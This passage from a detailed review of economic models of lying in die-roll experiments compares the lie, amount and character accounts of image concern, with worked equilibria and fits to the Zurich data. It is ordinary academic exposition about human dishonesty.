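The reply keeps self-image as an explanation by changing what the term means. In Mazar and colleagues' theory, people fool themselves about how dishonest they have been, and they have to explain away the distance between their report and the truth. In the Dufwenbergs' version, a person knows she lied and is comforted because an imagined onlooker couldn't tell. It is hard to see why she should care what that onlooker would guess when she knows the truth herself, though people do seem to feel embarrassed in private. In any case, the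 second version no longer describes a cost of the lie's size and belongs with the concern for reputation, even if nobody else is present.

### Evidence that size matters

The evidence that the cost of lying grows with the size of the lie comes partly from experiments that separate a lie's distance from the truth from the money it earns. Hilbig and Hessler (2013), in *What lies beneath*, noticed that in earlier studies a bigger lie had always paid more. People who avoided the biggest lies might therefore have been avoiding a large payment they hadn't earned, perhaps because large payments attract suspicion. Hilbig and Hessler altered the dice game to test distance on its own and ran it with 765 people, using real payments and full anonymity. People were less likely to lie for gain when the lie they needed was further from the truth.

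Hilbig and Hessler's result can be reconciled with the observed games, in which people who had seen a one lied far more often than people who had seen a nine. In Numbers, people far from the top also had the most to gain, and the money may have outweighed the distance. The result shows when people lie, not that liars who can choose the size of their lie will stop short of the most profitable one, and a linear cost of distance would be enough to produce it. Still, it is the best evidence that distance has some cost of its own, because an outsider who doesn't know what a person rolled can't hold the distance against her.

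Shalvi, Handgraaf and De Dreu (2011), in *Ethical Manoeuvring*, found a pattern that resembles a combination of a fixed cost and a size cost. Participants rolled a die privately under a cup, and the experimenters compared their reports with a walk-away value, the sum offered as an alternative to playing. Participants avoided over-reporting the highest outcome and avoided lies that would have gained them little. They over-reported intermediate outcomes when these paid substantially more than the walk-away value.

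A fixed cost explains why people don't tell tiny lies, and a cost that rises faster as the lie grows would explain why they avoid the largest ones. For the same reasons, a person with both costs in the example above skips the one-step lie and tells the two-step one. Shalvi and colleagues read the result as support for Mazar and colleagues' theory. But the highest outcome is also the most suspicious one to report, and since the roll was private, the experiment can't show whether people held back because of the size of the lie or because it would look suspicious.

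People judge large lies more harshly than small ones. *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants rated how dishonest various false reports of a die roll were. Lies with a large gap between the roll and the report scored 4.96 on average, and lies with a small gap scored 4.41. Whether the liar had an excuse mattered less. False reports that matched the second roll of the die scored 4.56, and those that didn't scored 4.81. However, these are ratings of other people's lies, and someone can think a large lie is worse without being willing to give up money to avoid telling one.

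Beck (2021), in *Dealing with Opportunism*, let people choose the size of a lie more freely. In the Continuous Deception Game, an advisor knows the best amount for an investor to invest and can tell her any figure, however false. The advisor gains if the investor is misled. Advisors overstated the optimum by about 148% on average, while investors suspected an overstatement of only 56%. The size of the lie also affected how people saw their own behaviour. Beck takes the results as support for the view that lying costs grow with the size of the lie, which agrees with an earlier experiment by Lundquist and colleagues (2009).

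That support is indirect. Advisors had a practical reason to limit their exaggeration, because an investor may disregard an absurd figure, and Beck finds that they considered their power to manipulate the investor when choosing the size of a lie. The average overstatement of 148% also suggests that any cost that grew with the size of the lie was too small to prevent large lies. The finding about self-perception is harder to explain by strategy alone, since an advisor's private view of her own honesty earns her nothing.

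Beck then had some advisors take an oath of honesty before playing. Those who still lied told barely smaller lies, although their lies should have shrunk if discomfort grows with the size of the lie and an oath makes lying more uncomfortable. The oath made people more likely to be either honest throughout or dishonest throughout, and Beck suggests that it pushes them into one basic decision about whether to lie at all. An oath may therefore raise the fixed cost of lying and leave any cost that grows with the size of the lie about the same.

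## Wanting not to be taken for a liar

Partial lies were more common in the unobserved games, where the experimenter could only guess who had lied. Some liars may therefore give up money to make a claim that looks less suspicious.

Khalmetski and Sliwka turned this idea into a model with exact predictions. The model is the general formula without the size cost, so on a scale from 0 to 5 where each step pays a franc, reporting *j* is worth

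U = j − t × L − α × [1 − ρ(j)]

where L is 1 for a lie and 0 for the truth. The fixed cost differs between people, while the image weight α is the same for everyone. The audience does nothing except form a belief. The difficulty is that the credibility of a report, ρ(j), depends on how many liars choose it, and liars choose it according to how credible it is.

### How suspicion moves liars down the scale

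Suppose that α is 4 and that fixed costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10.77 francs, a limit chosen to keep later figures round. If every liar claimed five, about 41% of fives would be lies. The reputational loss from claiming a five would then be 4 × 0.41 = 1.64 francs, leaving 3.36. Nobody would be lying about fours, so the audience would believe every four. Claiming a four would therefore be worth the full 4 francs, and any liar would do better by switching to it. All liars can claim five only if the reputational loss from doing so, α × [1 − ρ(5)], is no more than the one franc that separates a five from a four.

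So some liars switch to four. As they do, fours become less credible and fives more so, until the two are equally attractive. All liars rank the possible lies in the same way, because each pays her own fixed cost whichever lie she tells. For every report that liars use, therefore,

j − α × [1 − ρ(j)] = W

where W is the value of lying before the fixed cost, and is the same for all these reports. Rearranging gives the credibility that each of them must have:

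ρ(j) = 1 − (j − W) / α

Among the reports that liars use, each extra franc lowers credibility by 1/α, and the loss in reputation exactly cancels the gain in money.

Liars always use every report from some cutoff up to the top of the scale. If they claimed threes but never fours, the audience would believe every four, and a four also pays more, so they would all switch to fours. The cutoff is the smallest whole number above W. Each report that liars use is worth W to them after the loss from suspicion, so it must pay more than W. The report just below the cutoff loses nothing to suspicion, so liars would use it too if it paid more than W.

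Anyone who rolls the cutoff or higher tells the truth. Her honest report is already worth W, and a lie would be worth W − t. Someone who rolls a lower number *i* gets *i* for the truth and W − t for a lie, so she lies if

t < W − i

Nobody lies downwards, since that would mean giving up money and paying *t* as well.

The last step is to find W. The number of people who lie must equal the number of false reports the audience receives. If F(x) is again the share of people whose fixed cost is below x, this requires

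Σ F(W − i) = Σ (j − W) / (α − j + W)

The left side adds up the liars over all true values below the cutoff, and the right side adds up the lies over all reports at or above it. Each term on the right is (1 − ρ)/ρ, the number of lies for every honest report. More people lie when W is higher, so the left side rises with W. The top reports must also be more credible when W is higher, so they contain fewer lies and the right side falls. Khalmetski and Sliwka prove that the two sides are equal at exactly one W, so the model predicts a single distribution of reports. Their proof assumes that a few people would never lie for any gain the game offers, so that every number has some honest reporters.

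### The example worked through

When α is 4 and fixed costs range from 0 to 10.77, the solution is W = 3.5. The left side is (3.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5) / 10.77 = 0.743, and the right side is 0.5/3.5 + 1.5/2.5 = 0.743. The smallest whole number above 3.5 is 4, so liars claim a four or a five.

| Report | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
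| Worth if true (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Share of all reports | 11.3% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 15.9% | 19.0% | 26.7% |

The share of each low report is one sixth of the population minus those who rolled that number and lied. After a zero, the 32% of people with a fixed cost below 3.5 francs lie, and the other 68% make up 11.3% of all reports. The share of each high report is one sixth divided by its credibility, so the share of fours is 16.7% / 0.875 = 19.0%.

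About 12% of people lie, and roughly one liar in five claims a four. Fewer liars claim a four than a five because suspicion has to reduce the value of a four by only half a franc to bring it to 3.5, but has to reduce the value of a five by one and a half francs. The surplus of fours appears even though no one in the model minds a large lie more than a small one.

Lying by some people leaves honest people worse off. Someone who really rolls a five loses reputation worth 1.5 francs to her when she reports it, and ends up no better off than someone who really rolls a four.

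### Fewer lies, spread more widely

Changing the image weight and the fixed costs in the example gives these results:

| Image weight α | Fixed costs (francs) | W | People who lie | Reports liars use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10.77 | 5 | 23% | 5 |
| 1 | 0 to 10.77 | 4.47 | 19% | 5 |
| 4 | 0 to 10.77 | 3.5 | 12% | 4 and 5 |
| 4 | 0 to 40 | 4.15 | 4.5% | 5 |

A stronger image concern (a higher α) makes lying rarer but can widen the range of numbers that liars claim. At an α of 1, suspicion matters so little to liars that they would rather claim a five than a four even if the audience disbelieves fives more than half the time, but this is no longer true at an α of 4. Khalmetski and Sliwka prove that the pattern holds in general, and that once α is large enough, liars claim every number except the lowest.

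Higher fixed costs also make lying rarer, but they narrow the range of numbers that liars report or leave it unchanged. In the last row, so few people lie that 79% of reported fives are true, and liars no longer need to report lower numbers to look honest. An experiment that made people more honest could in principle show which of the two motives it had strengthened. The remaining lies should spread to lower numbers if it had strengthened image concern, and concentrate at the top if it had raised the fixed cost.

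A wider range of lies can hurt the person who relies on the reports, even if there are fewer lies. Khalmetski and Sliwka imagine a buyer choosing among products numbered 0 to 5, such as types of surgery. Only one suits him, and it earns him an amount equal to its number. Any other brings a ruinous loss, and he can also buy nothing. An expert who knows the right product recommends one, and she gains more from recommending higher numbers, whatever he then buys. Because a wrong product would ruin him, he follows only recommendations below the cutoff, which are certain to be true. With the figures in the table, he earns 1.44 on average when the expert's α is 1 and only 0.89 when it is 4, though she lies less often in the second case. If α were large enough, he could trust only a recommendation of product 0, which earns him nothing. A buyer who could bear the loss from an occasional mistake might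 well prefer the more image-conscious expert, since the share of lies falls towards zero as α grows.

### Higher stakes

Suppose each step on the scale pays *s* francs instead of one. Dividing every term by *s* gives the original model with a fixed cost of t/s and an image weight of α/s. Raising the stakes is therefore like weakening both motives, so lying must become more common.

The range of lies can move either way, because a weaker image concern narrows it and a lower fixed cost widens it. Khalmetski and Sliwka illustrate this by doubling the stakes in two populations with an α of 3.65. In one, most fixed costs are close to zero, and liars go from claiming three, four or five to claiming only four or five. In the other, fixed costs cluster around 5 francs, and all liars claim five at the lower stakes, but some claim four at the higher stakes.

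They connect the second case with Zurich, where the share of fours was 17.7% (14 of 79 students) at ordinary stakes and 27.5% (22 of 80) at triple stakes. But with so few students, that difference could easily be chance.

The prediction that higher stakes increase lying fits less well with the pooled data from 90 studies, which show no such effect across experiments. Khalmetski and Sliwka point out that the same meta-analysis does find the effect when it is limited to experiments that varied the stakes. They also suggest amending the model so that people feel some discomfort for each step of a lie, and this discomfort grows with the pay per step. The temptation to lie then depends on the pay minus the discomfort, so higher stakes have a weaker effect, and they make lying rarer if the discomfort grows faster than the pay. This amendment could explain almost any response to stakes, so it keeps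 the model consistent with the data without providing evidence for it.

### The fit to the Zurich data

Khalmetski and Sliwka fitted the model to the reports of the 389 Zurich students by choosing two numbers, the image weight and the spread of the fixed costs. They assumed that fixed costs follow the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero, so that small costs are the most common. The best fit has an α of 3.65 and a spread of 2.96 francs. W is then 3.05, and the model predicts:

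| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Fitted model | 5.0% | 8.1% | 12.0% | 16.4% | 22.5% | 35.8% |

The model's mean squared error is 6.8, compared with 29.9 for the best version without image concern. Khalmetski and Sliwka report that this improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.021) and that the model fits the pooled data of Abeler and colleagues similarly well.

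The model has only two parameters to fit six shares, so it can fail, and it does fail slightly. It predicts too few fours and too many threes, each by about two standard errors. With W at 3.05, someone who has rolled a three would gain only 0.05 francs by lying, so nearly everyone who rolls a three should report it, but in Zurich about a quarter apparently did not.

No choice of parameters removes the problem. If everyone who rolled a four or a five reported it, 61% of reported fours and 48% of reported fives were true. The two reports would be equally attractive at those credibilities only if α were about 7.3. But W would then be about 1.2, so liars would also claim twos and threes, which students under-reported. Partial lying in Zurich was therefore more concentrated on the second-best number than the model allows.

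The model can also describe the observed games of Gneezy and colleagues. Participants handed in their report on paper, so they may have been unsure whether the experimenter would look up the stored number before paying them. Suppose they expected a check with probability *q*. A liar then loses α if the check happens and α × (1 − ρ) if it does not. She therefore behaves like someone in an unobserved game with a fixed cost of t + qα and an image weight of (1 − q)α. The possibility of a check turns part of her image concern into a fixed cost, which should reduce lying and push the remaining lies towards the top.

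The estimates move in the expected directions. The image weight falls from 3.18 in the unobserved game to 2.45 in the observed one, and the spread of fixed costs rises from 4.98 to 10.18 euros. The range of numbers that liars report shrinks from the top three of the ten to the top two. The size of the change in fixed costs is less convincing, because these spreads imply that the average cost rises from about 4 euros to about 8, and even a check that was sure to happen should add no more than α, or 3.18 euros. But the averages depend heavily on the assumed bell curve, because we can't tell from the data how high the costs of the most honest people are.

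### Why image concern needs a cost of lying

If we drop the fixed cost of lying and keep only the concern for reputation, the true value disappears from the formula. A person who rolled a zero and one who rolled a five then face the same choice, because each report brings the same payment and the same suspicion whichever of them makes it. Neither has any reason of her own to report what she saw.

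They may then all report the same number. If α is 4 and everybody claims five, one claim in six is true, and a five is worth 5 − 4 × 5/6 = 1.67 francs. If the audience assumes that anyone who claims a different number is lying, a four is worth 4 − 4 = 0, so nobody wants to switch. The audience would learn nothing from such reports, but real participants report all six numbers.

A very small fixed cost is enough to prevent this, because it makes people tell the truth when they would otherwise be indifferent. But a cost that small doesn't match the data. With α at 4 and fixed costs close to zero, half of all people would lie, claiming threes, fours and fives. Nobody would report a zero, a one or a two, because anyone who rolled one of them could do better by lying. In Zurich, a quarter of students reported these numbers. Khalmetski and Sliwka prove more generally that if liars claim neither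 of the two lowest numbers, as they do in experiments, the share of people reporting the lowest number falls to zero as fixed costs approach zero. With a much larger α, some people would still report zero, but only if some liars claimed ones.

The wish to look honest can explain why a liar reports less than the maximum, but explaining why people report a low roll truthfully still requires a fixed cost of lying that is large for many people.

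### More general costs and unequal chances

*Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, by Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, combines the same two motives in a model with fewer restrictions. Some outcomes can be more likely than others, and the direct cost of a lie can grow nonlinearly with its size. As a result, the model no longer gives a complete formula for the share of each report.

The main pattern still holds. *Signaling motives in lying games* (Fries, 2024) describes an equilibrium in both models in which people lie only if their number is at or below a threshold, and falsely claim only numbers above it. Numbers at or below the threshold are therefore under-reported, since some people who saw them lie and nobody falsely claims them. Numbers above it are over-reported.

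These results do not require a fair die. If outcome *j* has probability p(j) and lying has only a fixed cost, a report in the liars' range makes up a share p(j) / ρ(j) of all reports, and a report below it makes up p(j) × [1 − F(W − j)]. The prediction that better-paid reports are always more common does depend on a fair die. A top number that rarely comes up may stay rare among the reports, and claiming it looks more suspicious, which is why Gneezy and colleagues used its probability to test the model.

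A linear size cost remains undetectable when people also care about their image. Suppose again that each franc gained by lying causes θ francs' worth of discomfort, with θ below 1. Because nobody lies downwards, reporting *j* after seeing *i* is worth

(1 − θ) × j + θ × i − t × L − α × [1 − ρ(j)]

The term θ × i is the same whatever she reports, so it can't affect her choice. Dividing the rest by (1 − θ) gives the original model, with t / (1 − θ) in place of *t* and α / (1 − θ) in place of α. If θ is one half, people behave as if they had no size cost and twice the fixed cost and image weight. The estimate of 3.65 for Zurich could therefore come from students whose true α was 1.8 and who also disliked larger lies.

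But if the cost of lying rises at an increasing rate with the size of the lie, the best lie depends on the number the liar saw. Reporting a five is a bigger lie for someone who rolled a zero than for someone who rolled a three, so W is no longer the same for all liars and the derivation above doesn't hold.

### Can people behave as if they had solved this?

Most participants have never seen the equation that determines W. Taken literally, though, the model requires them to know how many others will lie, work out how credible each report is, and choose among the suspicious reports in the right proportions.

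The proportions are the easier part to defend. Khalmetski and Sliwka show that nobody has to randomise. Some liars can always claim four and others always five, and the predictions are the same as long as the overall proportions are. People may also differ in how much they mind suspicion, with those who mind it more preferring a four to a five. The 2023 version of Fries's paper notes that economists usually assume everyone has the same image weight because this makes the mathematics tractable, and cites experimental evidence that the weights vary.

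However, the reports of the Zurich students who came twice give some support to the idea that people randomise. On their second visit, students who had first claimed four and those who had first claimed five made indistinguishable reports. If some students had a lasting preference for four, the less suspicious lie, those who had first claimed it should have been more likely to claim it again. Only those who had first claimed less than four were more likely than others to do so again.

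To worry about being believed, people may need only a rough sense that high claims look bad, and that sense would be accurate. Bašić and Quercia (2022), whose work Fries discusses, found that observers were less willing to employ or lend money to people who had reported high payoffs in a die-roll game. People also seem to respond to how many others could be lying. Feess and Kerzenmacher (2018) allowed only some of the participants who had tossed the losing side of a virtual coin to claim the winning side, and varied how many. When more people could lie, a smaller share of them did. The model predicts this because a winning claim is less credible when more losers can make it.

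People can also misjudge how suspicious a claim will look, which can change the lie they prefer. The Zurich newcomers guessed that 28% of reports would be fives and 17% would be fours. If they had been right, 60% of reported fives and 98% of reported fours would have been true. To a liar with an α of 3.65, a four would then have been worth 3.9 francs and a five only 3.5. At the actual shares of true reports, a four was worth 2.6 francs and a five 3.1. Liars who shared the newcomers' beliefs would therefore have claimed fours more often than the fitted model predicts, and the actual reports differ from the model in the same direction. The weak part of the model may be its assumption that beliefs are correct, and the wish to avoid suspicion may still explain the fours.

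Evidence on what people do when their beliefs change is less favourable to the model. It predicts that someone who learns that lying is more common than she thought will find high claims less credible and become less willing to lie. When Abeler and colleagues raised people's estimates of how much others lie, lying fell slightly but not significantly. Fries reviews three other experiments that told participants how much others had lied. These usually found no effect on average, but people who had underestimated lying lied more once they knew, and people who had overestimated it lied less, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. In the Rennes experiment of Le Maux and colleagues, participants responded to such information even though the computer recorded every lie, so credibility could not have been the reason.

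These experiments also have a weakness, because people who underestimate how common lying is may differ in other ways from people who overestimate it. But the simplest explanation is that some participants treat other people's lies as permission to lie. Fries argues that concern for reputation can also produce this response if the audience judges a person's character instead of the single lie, because a lie reveals less about character when nearly everyone tells it.

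## What the audience judges: the lie, the amount or the character

Khalmetski and Sliwka assume that people fear being thought to have lied, whatever the size of the lie (the lie account). But a liar might not mind being suspected of taking one franc too many, yet hate being suspected of taking five (the amount account). Or she might care less about this one report than about whether the audience thinks she is an honest person (the character account). Economists have modelled both the amount and character accounts, and each can explain why liars stop short of the maximum.

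### The amount of suspected cheating

The amount account comes from Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg. In their model, reporting *j* is worth

j − θ × D(j)

where D(j) is the amount by which the audience thinks people who report *j* have overclaimed, on average. If it thinks that half of those who claim a five rolled a five and the other half rolled a three, D(5) is one franc. Lies downwards count as zero. Here θ is the loss a person feels for each franc of suspected cheating, not for each franc she really took.

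The model has no inner cost of lying, so a given report is worth the same to everyone, whatever they rolled. A report of zero is always worth nothing, because nobody can exaggerate by reporting the lowest number.

Universal honesty can't be an equilibrium, however large θ is. If everyone told the truth, the audience would believe every report, so D(j) would be zero for every j. Reporting a five would then be worth the full five francs to anyone, so everyone with a lower-paying roll would report a five.

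Everyone claiming five can be an equilibrium, but only if θ is at most 2. The average roll is worth 2.5 francs, so the audience would suspect people of overclaiming by 2.5 francs on average, and claiming five would be worth 5 − 2.5θ. If θ is above 2, that value is negative, and people would do better to report zero.

### The equilibrium for a θ of 3

Above 2 the model has many equilibria. The Dufwenbergs favour one in which people use every number, nobody lies downwards, and a person's chance of falsely claiming a given number is the same whichever lower number she rolled. Since people use every number, all reports must be equally attractive. A zero is worth nothing, so the others must be worth nothing too, which requires

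D(j) = j / θ

With a θ of 3, the suspected overclaim on a five must therefore be 5/3 francs. Let *q* be the share of people who claim five after each lower roll. For every honest five there are 5*q* false ones, which overclaim by five, four, three, two and one francs, or 15*q* francs in total. So

15q / (1 + 5q) = 5/3

and *q* is 1/4. For every honest five there are 1.25 false ones, so fives make up 2.25/6 = 37.5% of all reports.

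The same calculation then works for four. Three quarters of those who rolled a four or less have not claimed a five. Those of them who rolled a four report it, and a share *r* of the others falsely claim it. Their overclaims of four, three, two and one francs give 10r / (1 + 4r) = 4/3, so *r* is 2/7. Fours therefore make up 3/4 × (1 + 8/7) / 6 = 26.8% of reports. Continuing down the scale gives:

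| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the report is a lie | 0% | 33% | 44% | 50% | 53% | 56% |
| Share of all reports in the model | 1.8% | 5.4% | 10.7% | 17.9% | 26.8% | 37.5% |
| Zurich students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

The Dufwenbergs call their model's likeness to the Zurich data eerie, and the match is very close at the top of the scale. Their model predicts the surplus of fours almost exactly, while Khalmetski and Sliwka's fitted model understates it. The Dufwenbergs' mean squared error is higher, at 9.9 against 6.8, but they chose only one parameter, while Khalmetski and Sliwka fitted two.

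The model fits the low end badly, predicting about seven zeros among the 389 students when there were 25. In the model, only 11% of people who roll a zero admit it, compared with an estimated 39% in Zurich. A higher θ produces more zeros but fewer fives. At a θ of 4.7, the model matches the number of zeros, but its share of fives falls to 26%. As in the lie account, an inner cost of lying would be the obvious fix. The Dufwenbergs left it out to isolate the effect of suspicion, but thought it plausible to combine the two.

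The amount account fits the evidence on stakes better than the lie account does. If the audience judges the amount, tripling all payments also triples what it suspects people gained by cheating, so the same reports remain best. This agrees with pooled data from 90 studies, in which stakes made no difference, but not with experiments in which they did.

The model also assumes that everybody has the same θ. Honest reports, partial lies and maximal lies appear together because people find them equally good. This is elegant but hard to believe, because when people report repeatedly, some are honest every time and others exaggerate every time. Identical people choosing afresh in each round would rarely do that.

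### Too many equilibria

With θ still at 3, everyone reporting zero is also an equilibrium. If the audience assumes that anyone who reports a positive number *j* actually rolled a zero, that report is worth *j* − 3*j*, which is negative, so nobody makes it.

In another equilibrium, 80% of the people who roll one to five report zero and the rest tell the truth. Half of those who roll zero report it, and the other half spread their claims evenly over one to five. People who rolled zero therefore make a third of the claims of each positive number, so D(j) is j/3, as the equilibrium requires. Three quarters of all reports are zeros.

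So the same preferences can produce 1.8%, 75% or 100% zeros. Other patterns require a stronger dislike of suspicion, meaning a higher θ. With a six-sided die, θ must be above 6 for an equilibrium in which only people who rolled a zero lie, and their lies cover every number. It must be above 10 for one in which people exaggerate by a single step.

(The 2016 working paper gives everyone claiming the maximum as the only equilibrium when θ is below 1, but its own definition allows others. With a θ of 0.9, everyone could report one franc. That is worth 0.85 francs, while a five is worth only 0.50 if the audience assumes that anyone who claims it rolled a zero.)

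The Dufwenbergs chose their equilibrium because people report every number in it, no one lies downward, and it exists for a scale of any length once θ exceeds 2. These are sensible reasons, but the good fit still depends on the choice of equilibrium as well as on the assumed motive.

Some people tell downward lies. The Dufwenbergs mention a die-roll study of nuns by Utikal and Fischbacher (2013), in which nobody reported either of the two best-paid numbers. In *Lying to appear honest*, Barron (2019) had 100 people in Berlin roll two dice privately. One die paid two euros a point and the other ten cents, and a six counted as zero on both. On the ten-cent die, 63% reported a number from zero to two, when honest reporting would give 50%. Half of the participants reported a high number on the two-euro die and a low number on the ten-cent die, twice the share expected if everyone had been honest.

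People who reported high on one die and low on the other seem to have given up a little money to make a lucrative claim look honest. Reporting high on both would have brought them more money and less suspicion from an audience with correct beliefs, because at most about half of them could have been telling the truth, compared with nearly all of the 26% who reported high on both dice. Barron therefore regards the result as consistent with the general idea of the image models but not with their exact predictions. He also points out that, according to Abeler and colleagues, the Dufwenbergs' model cannot fully explain the data in Abeler and colleagues' meta-study.

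### Wanting to seem an honest person

The character account, which Fries develops, keeps the fixed cost of lying and changes what the audience estimates. Reporting *j* is worth

j − t × L + μ × M(j)

where M(j) is the audience's average estimate of *t* among people who report *j*, and μ is how much a person cares about that estimate. She wants the audience to think that lying costs her a lot.

Fries explains the difference with the example of a professor who, on the day of an exam, gets messages from students saying they are sick. Sickness is the only excuse the university accepts. Some of the students are sick, some are healthy but have another emergency, and some are shirking. An emergency is a stronger reason to lie, so it leads both dishonest and fairly honest students to lie.

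To illustrate the two effects with invented numbers, suppose students' costs of lying are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so the average is 5. A shirker lies if her cost is below 2, and a student with an emergency lies if hers is below 6. Shirkers who lie then have an average cost of 1, and students with an emergency who lie have an average cost of 3.

| | Messages that are true | Professor's average estimate of the sender's *t* |
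|---|---|---|
| 10% of students sick, no emergencies | 36% | 2.4 |
| 20% sick, no emergencies | 56% | 3.2 |
| 10% sick, half of the healthy have an emergency | 22% | 3.0 |

In the second row, the professor thinks better of the senders because more of them are telling the truth. Fries calls this the credibility effect. In the third row, fewer are telling the truth than in the first, but she still thinks better of the senders because the typical liar now has a serious reason. This is the honour-stigma effect. Under the lie account, only the first column of figures matters, so a wave of emergencies would damage the senders' reputations.

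For a game with two outcomes, Fries shows that the reputation a person loses by reporting the better one is

[1 − ρ] × (M_honest − M_liar) / (1 − p)

where ρ is the credibility of the better report and *p* the chance of the better outcome. M_honest and M_liar are the average costs of those who tell the truth and those who lie after seeing the worse outcome. Suspicion does more damage when lying separates good characters from bad ones more sharply. In the lie account the loss is simply 1 − ρ.

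In the character account, liars still prefer less suspicious numbers, so it predicts partial lies for essentially the same reason as the lie account. Its cutoff also works the same way, and Fries can calibrate it to the same data. The reports in an ordinary die-roll experiment therefore can't show which account is right.

### Where the accounts part ways

Fries identifies three changes to which the two accounts predict different responses.

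Suppose that the lowest number becomes more likely and the highest of the numbers that liars avoid claiming becomes less likely. More people are then strongly tempted to lie, so lying increases. Under the lie account, high claims become less credible and liars spread out to lower numbers. Under the character account, a lie also reflects less badly on the liar, because more liars were strongly tempted. If this effect is large enough, some people who would otherwise have been honest also lie, and lies concentrate at the top of the range.

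If more exceptionally honest people join the population, the lie account implies that high claims become more credible, so any given person becomes more willing to lie. The character account implies that she becomes less willing, because an honest report now groups her with people who are more honest on average. If lying costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the average costs of honest people and liars differ by 5, and stretching the range to 20 doubles the difference. Fries connects this with the excuse that "nobody is perfect", which has the reverse effect, because a person who believes that no one is exceptionally honest loses less by lying.

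If the audience already knows everyone's character well, one report can't change its mind much. The character account then predicts that a given person will lie more and that fewer lies will be partial. For example, narrowing the range of costs from 0–10 to 2–8 reduces the difference between honest people and liars from 5 to 3. The lie account predicts that a narrower range makes a given person less likely to lie where lying is already common, and more likely where it is not. Fries warns that policies that record people's past conduct could therefore encourage lying.

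The results on the last two changes assume that costs are spread evenly over a range, and Fries acknowledges that they may not hold for very uneven distributions.

### Learning how much other people lie

If the audience judges whether someone lied, news that lying is common should discourage people from lying. The same is normally true if the audience judges the amount of cheating, because it suspects more cheating when there are more liars.

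Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut (2015), in *Lifting the veil of ignorance*, found the reverse. They had 466 people report a die roll, told some of them about other people's lying, and had everyone roll again. Lying spread among those who were told, compared with those who were not. A follow-up experiment showed that the effect depended on how much lying people had expected. Rauhut (2013), in *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, measured both expectations and lying, and concluded that such information can spread dishonesty or restore honesty. The three experiments in Fries's review are these two and one by Akın (2019).

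The character account is consistent with a rise in lying, because a lie that even decent people tell is less shameful. Fries also cites an experiment by Bicchieri and colleagues (2023), in which participants justified their own lies by persuading themselves that lying was more common than it was. Someone who worried only about credibility would have no reason to adopt that belief, because it makes her own claim look less believable.

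In the Rennes experiment, the computer recorded every lie, and the amount taken was never in doubt. The response to such news there therefore counts against both the idea that the audience judges the lie and the idea that it judges the amount.

But people may simply be imitating others, and the character account fits these results partly because it could fit almost any result. If people took the same news as a sign that high claims are now suspicious, the account would predict less lying. Fries concedes that it is difficult to imagine an experiment of this type that could falsify the model, because researchers can't control how people interpret the information.

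### Whether high numbers cost people trust

All three accounts depend on an audience that thinks worse of people who report high numbers. Bašić and Quercia (2020, revised 2022), in *The Influence of Self and Social Image Concerns on Lying*, described the die-roll game to 100 students in Bonn and asked how likely it was that a person making each report had lied. The average answer, given in the paper's first version, rose from 6% for the lowest number to 55% for the highest. The 55% is close to the estimate for Zurich, where 52% of reported fives were lies if every student who rolled a five reported it.

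The students also rated their agreement with six statements about people who had made various reports. The higher the report, the less they trusted the person and the less willing they were to give her a job or a loan, share a flat with her, buy a car from her or vote for her. Audiences evidently judge character from a single number. But the ratings may just follow from the belief that the person lied, and they can't show which of these judgements a liar fears.

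Bašić and Quercia also tested whether an audience changes what people report. In a laboratory, 531 students rolled a die privately and earned up to five euros. For some, another student appeared on screen and watched their face and reports live, but couldn't see the die. Others saw live video of themselves, and a control group watched a silent recording of a newsreader. Honest reports would average 3.5. The averages were 4.34 with an observer, 4.62 with their own face and 4.70 with the newsreader. Only the observer made a statistically significant difference, and it was modest (p = 0.038, or 0.059 after adjusting for personal characteristics).

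In a second experiment, 306 people reported a die roll to an experimenter during a video call. The experimenter always saw them, but their own screen showed either the experimenter's face or their own. Those who saw the experimenter reported 3.99 on average, and those who saw themselves reported 4.40.

These results count somewhat against the Dufwenbergs' suggestion that people can serve as their own audience. If an imagined onlooker were enough, a real one should add little. Bašić and Quercia caution that seeing one's own face may have been too weak a reminder, or that a lie that costs only the experimenter money may barely trouble a person's conscience. In the first version of their paper, they note that a concern for reputation alone could explain their findings if this concern depends on the size of the lie, as in the amount account.

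### Observations that could decide

Nobody seems to have tested the three accounts directly against one another. IDEAS, an online bibliography of economics, lists dozens of papers that cite the Dufwenbergs' model, but as of February 2026 none has a title that refers to such a test. The closest recent paper is Okano and Goto (2024), a dice experiment on partial lying and social image in groups and individuals.

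Fries counts 24 papers in the meta-study by Abeler and colleagues that use a single die roll. In eight of them, the most common report in at least one experiment was below the maximum. In one, by Ruffle and Tobol (2014), Israeli soldiers reported a roll to an army official, and a higher number meant earlier leave. Most of the soldiers who lied claimed the second-best number. The lie account has difficulty explaining this pattern. If more people claim a five than a six when six pays best, the five is both less credible and less rewarding, so liars should switch to six. The character account can explain the pattern if some people care more about their image than others do.

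A better test would vary what the audience learns about liars. Suppose that an experimenter checks some of the reports and announces who lied. In one version she announces only that, and in the other she also announces what the liar had rolled. The extra detail should have these effects:

| | After a low roll | After a roll nearer the top |
|---|---|---|
| Lie account | No change | No change |
| Amount account | Less lying | More lying |
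| Character account | More lying | Less lying |

Fries derives the predictions for the lie and character accounts. Under the character account, a liar who rolled a zero can show that she gave in only to a strong temptation, while one who rolled a four is shown to lie for a single franc. The Dufwenbergs' formula gives the prediction for the amount account, because the announcement reveals that the first liar took five francs and the second took one. The money would have to come from the experimenter, because a large lie that takes money from another participant may also suggest a callous character, which makes the amount and character accounts harder to tell apart.

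Fries proposes another test, in which people first say whether they want a chance to report their own result or prefer the experimenter to record it. Under the character account, asking for the chance is itself suspicious, so people ask only if they intend to lie, and fewer ask when a good result is likely anyway. Under the lie account, only the report can arouse suspicion, so the odds of a good result should not affect how many people ask.

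## Choosing a claim that will be believed

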